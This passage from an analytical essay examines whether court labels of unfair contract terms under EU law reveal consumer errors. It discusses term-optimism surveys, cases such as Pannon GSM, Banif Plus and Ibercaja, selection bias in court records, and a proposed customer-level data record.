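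The reading rates also affect what businesses gain from unfair terms. Economists have often argued that a minority of careful readers protects everyone else, because sellers can't afford to lose them. Bakos and colleagues cite a numerical example in which a third of buyers must be informed for this to work. They estimate that offering maintenance and support, a term that favours buyers, would cost a software company more than losing every informed buyer. This would probably hold even if ten times as many people read the terms. Sellers may still worry about their reputation, as Bakos and colleagues point out, but few will lose sales directly because of a bad clause.

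If nobody reads the terms, companies have little reason to compete on them, so inattention may be why a customer has no better offer. But one customer who read everything would still face the same offers, so signing was not that customer's error.

### What people expect without reading

People who haven't read a contract may still know roughly what it contains. New car buyers, for example, know that the warranty doesn't last forever. Ayres and Schwartz therefore focus on "term optimism", where a consumer doesn't know what a term provides and values the contract more than they would if they knew. Someone who wrongly believes their home insurance covers floods is term optimistic. Term optimism is much closer to an exploited error than unfairness is, because it depends on what the consumer believes.

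Ayres and Schwartz propose that American regulators should make mass-market sellers survey their customers' expectations from time to time. A term would be enforceable even in small print if it was at least as good as the median customer expected. If more than half of customers wrongly expected something better, the seller could enforce the term only by disclosing it in a standard warning box, with the terms that matter most to consumers at the top. Ayres and Schwartz expect competition to make companies correct customers who think the terms are worse than they are, because that mistake loses sales, but a company has no such reason to correct customers who think its terms are better.

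To show how such a survey could work, Ayres and Schwartz paid 242 people at Yale and in a New Haven grocery store \$5 each to answer 25 questions about Facebook's terms. One question asked whether Facebook could show your grandmother an advertisement with your name and photo because you had "liked" a pizza restaurant's page, and 54% knew that it could. Randomly chosen respondents could answer "I have no idea", while the others had to give their best guess.

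Based on the answers of respondents who had to guess, 21 of the 25 terms would have needed no warning, although 77% of all respondents said they had never read the document. A significant majority was too optimistic about the other four terms (the article gives the number as five elsewhere). Even the people who would have chosen "I have no idea" seem to have known something, since Ayres and Schwartz estimate that 41% of them would have guessed correctly, which is better than chance.

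So not having read a term is a poor proxy for not knowing about it. But a majority threshold, which makes sense for a regulator, hides many individual mistakes. On the pizza question, 46% were wrong, although some of them were too pessimistic. If the random split was even, about 120 people had to guess, and roughly 58% of them would have had to be too optimistic for the share to be significantly more than half. A program inferring one person's preferences can't assume that this person shares the majority's beliefs.

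The wording of the questions matters too. Ayres and Schwartz note that people may answer differently if asked whether a website may use their photographs than if asked whether it may sell photographs of them and their friends to advertise funeral homes. The respondents were young, and 29% had some legal education. Ayres and Schwartz present the survey as a demonstration and say it can't support conclusions about particular terms.

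The larger gap in inferring errors from labels is that the survey doesn't show who would have refused the contract. Respondents rated how important each term was to them, but someone can think a term is important, be wrong about it, and still stay on Facebook because their friends are there.

### Clauses that cost the customer little or nothing

A court judges a clause as it stood when the parties signed. RPC's *Unfair Contract Terms Directive*, a law firm's note on a Dutch case about shares bought with borrowed money, explains that the assessment can't depend on later events beyond the parties' control. A clause can therefore be unfair even if it never takes effect. If a clause lets a company close accounts without notice, and the company does this to one customer in 500 at a cost to that customer of 200 euros, the expected cost of the clause is 0.40 euros per customer, which few people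 would turn down a useful service to avoid.

The reply is that bearing a risk leaves people worse off even when nothing happens, which is why they buy insurance. Clauses can also do harm without a court applying them. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) reports four studies of contracts formed through fraud, which found that clauses people hadn't read when they signed significantly harmed them once they discovered the deception. A customer who drops a justified complaint because of such a clause has lost something. This makes $v$ larger than a count of the times a company used the clause would suggest, but it doesn't show that $v$ is larger than $s$.

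A clause that names a distant court can harm some people much more than others. In *Pannon GSM* (2009), a Hungarian mobile phone company sued a subscriber, Erzsébet Sustikné Győrfi, in Budaörs, where the company had its main office. She lived on invalidity benefit 275 kilometres away, with no direct train or bus, so the clause was a serious obstacle for her. It would not have harmed a subscriber who lived in Budaörs or one who never had a dispute with the company. All three would have signed the same clause, and a corpus would give it a single label.

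The clause may also lower the price. Suppose it saves the business $g$ euros per customer, competition forces the business to pass on a share $\theta$ of that saving, and the clause costs the customer $v$ euros. The customer's net gain is $\theta g - v$. With $g = 5$, $\theta = 0.8$ and $v = 3$, customers gain 1 euro each, including those who never noticed the clause. With $v = 6$, they lose 2 euros. The clause and its label can be identical in both cases. The directive's preamble lets a judge consider the price when assessing other terms, so a court may recognise some of these bargains, but a label doesn't contain the numbers needed to check whether customers gained.

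A business doesn't always benefit when customers overlook a clause. On April Fools' Day 2010, the British video game retailer Gamestation added a term requiring customers to surrender their immortal souls on request. More than 7,000 people bought something that day, and all ticked a box saying they understood the conditions. This is a very clear case of acceptance without preference, but the company gained only publicity.

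### Costly mistakes that leave no label

Article 4(2) of the directive exempts prices and terms defining the contract's main subject from the unfairness test if they are clearly worded. This is presumably because customers pay most attention to these terms, so competition is more likely to keep them in check, and because judges have no obvious standard for the right price of a telephone or a holiday.

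But people can consider a price carefully and still misjudge it. Someone might buy a gym membership for 480 euros a year and go six times, paying 80 euros a visit when a day pass costs 12. They understood the contract but overestimated how often they would go. The gym keeps 408 euros more than it would have earned from day passes, and no court will label the price unfair. If the same contract sends disputes to a distant court, that clause may well be labelled unfair, although it probably costs this customer nothing.

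The exemption depends on how the contract is written. In a Spanish case about the index that determined a mortgage's interest rate, the estimated extra cost was between 18,000 and 21,000 euros. According to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of unfair terms*, the Court held that national judges must always check whether a term on the main subject matter is clear and comprehensible. If it is obscure, the judge can assess its fairness. If it is clear, it is exempt, so a corpus of unfair terms will not include it even if agreeing to it was a 20,000-euro mistake for the borrower.

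The exemption also varies between countries, because the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Caja de Ahorros* (2010) that member states may let judges review such terms even when they are clearly worded. *The Unfair Contract Terms Directive*, a law article, argues for extending the directive in this way, which would bring it closer to Swedish and Nordic law. An unlabelled price therefore means different things in different countries, and a corpus covering several countries should record whether a court could have reviewed the price.

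Even a wider review wouldn't find the gym membership unfair, since 480 euros is a fair price for someone who goes three times a week. The methods for correcting missing labels don't help either, because in most countries a clearly worded price has no chance of being labelled unfair.

### Consumers who keep an unfair term

European law recognises that someone might want an unfair term. In *Pannon GSM*, the Court of Justice held that a judge who finds a term unfair must not apply it, "except if the consumer opposes that non-application". Mrs Sustikné Győrfi could therefore have told the judge that she preferred to have the case heard in Budaörs.

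Under *Banif Plus Bank* (2013), a judge who raises the unfairness of a term without being asked must generally tell both parties and invite their views, which lets the judge learn what the consumer wants. If the consumer knows that the term isn't binding and still wants to keep it, the Court treats this as "free and informed consent". The judge doesn't have to wait for the consumer to ask for the term's removal, so if the consumer stays silent, the judge removes it.

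This procedure is close to what a program would need. Someone with legal training points out the clause, explains that it has no force, and asks the person who signed it what they want. A court file showing that the consumer kept the clause would be good evidence that they wanted it, because they could have dropped it.

A consumer who drops the clause gives much weaker evidence of an error. The rest of the contract usually stands at the same price, so anyone with $v > 0$ should drop it. In *Banif Plus*, clause 29 of a loan agreement made the borrower pay all outstanding instalments, including interest and an insurance fee, if the bank ended the loan because of his breach. When the court told the borrower, Mr Csipai, that the clause was unfair, he replied that the bank's claim was excessive and that he owed only the capital. By then he had stopped paying and the bank was suing him. His answer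 doesn't show whether he would have turned down the loan in 2006 if someone had explained clause 29 to him.

Keeping an unfair term can be ambiguous too. Sometimes the contract can't continue without the term, and a borrower may keep it because they can't afford to repay the whole loan at once.

A signed document that looks like an informed choice may not be one. After Spain's Supreme Court ruled against unclear floor clauses in 2013, the bank Ibercaja began renegotiating its mortgages. In *Ibercaja Banco* (2020), a borrower had accepted a cut in her minimum interest rate from 3.25% to 2.35%, given up her right to sue, and written by hand that she understood the new minimum. But according to the Spanish court, the bank hadn't given her a copy of the agreement or let her take it away to read. The Court of Justice held that such a waiver counts only if the consumer knew at the time that the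 original term wasn't binding and what followed from that. *Polish bankruptcy law fails consumers with unfair loan terms* (2025) describes a similar problem in a bankruptcy case, where a borrower without a lawyer acknowledged every debt on the trustee's list, probably without realising that he or she could object to unfair terms.

### Who would appear in the court records

For a while, Polish law came close to producing a standard record of informed choices. According to UOKiK, the Polish Supreme Court decided in 2021 that the consequences of a contract's invalidity start only once the consumer declares that they reject the unfair term, understand what invalidity would mean, and agree to it. The Court of Justice ruled out such a requirement in its order of 3 May 2024 in *BNP Paribas Bank Polska*. Borrowers no longer have to make a formal declaration to get their rights, but as a result courts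 don't collect these statements systematically.

Borrowers also have reasons to choose their words carefully. *Limitation periods and restitution after loan invalidity* (2026) reports on *Falucka*, an April 2026 judgment on the time limit for a bank's repayment claim and on a borrower's declaration that they knew they had to repay the loan. A statement that can affect a large debt is made partly for its legal effect, and a lawyer may have drafted it.

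The people who end up in court also don't represent everyone who signs. Suppose 1,000 customers sign a contract with an unfair clause. If someone explained the clause to them, 400 would keep it and 600 would reject it. People who don't mind the clause seldom get into disputes about it, so perhaps one in 400 of them goes to court, compared with one in 20 of the others. The court files then contain one customer who would keep the clause and 30 who would reject it. A program trained on these files would estimate that about 3% of customers would keep the clause, when the true figure in this example is 40%.

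Researchers could correct for this if they knew the two rates, but the customers who never go to court leave no record of their views. Some are content, while others don't know their rights or can't afford to sue. In *Pannon GSM*, the Court treated both of these obstacles as reasons to protect people who raise no objection. Court records could therefore supply some well-documented examples of informed choices, but researchers can't use them to estimate how common such choices are.

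### The record that would separate error from preference

A corpus designed for this purpose would have to start from customers instead of disputes. This table lists the fields, using an invented customer of an online storage company as an example.

| Field | What it should contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clause | The clause and the whole contract, with country and date | The company may delete files seven days after a missed payment |
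| Choice | The offers available, their prices and the one taken | Paid 20 euros a year; a rival without the clause cost 24 |
| What the customer noticed | Pages opened, and what the customer expected before any explanation | Never opened the terms; expected a month's grace |
| Choice after disclosure | The decision after a plain explanation, with the same offers and prices | Switched to the rival |
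| Verdict | Who judged the clause, under which law and how certainly | A consumer lawyer: potentially unfair |

The prices have to stay the same, or the customer could drop the clause for free, as Mr Csipai could. The choice should also involve real money, since it's easy to tell an interviewer that you would pay 4 euros more. The researchers should explain a harmless clause to some of the customers, to check whether the explanation itself frightens people into switching.

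With these fields, a program could tell apart cases that a label alone runs together.

| Noticed the clause at first? | After disclosure | Verdict | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Switches | Unfair | A mistake, and an exploited one if the business gained |
| No | Stays | Unfair | Didn't know, but chose the best available offer |
| Yes | Stays | Unfair | Accepted the clause knowingly |
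| No | Switches | Fair, or outside review | A mistake that the law leaves alone |

The program can recognise a mistake in any of these rows without the verdict, which is included so that researchers can measure how well verdicts predict mistakes. If 30% of customers switch when they learn of an unfair clause and 5% switch when they learn of a fair one, a label is useful evidence in contracts where nobody has asked the customers. If the figures are 12% and 10%, the label is nearly useless. The records could also provide the estimates of attention and dislike that the choice model in the previous section lacked.

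Estimating the share of customers who switch, to within five percentage points, takes about 400 customers per clause. At the \$5 per customer that Ayres and Schwartz paid, that is \$2,000 per clause, which is small compared with the 110,000 euros spent building AGB-DE. Their proposal would also make sellers pay for part of the record, since companies would have to publish what their customers expect. It wouldn't show what customers choose once the clause is disclosed to them. A price-comparison website could collect that without the sellers' help by showing the clause in plain words to a random half of its visitors and recording which offers each half chooses.
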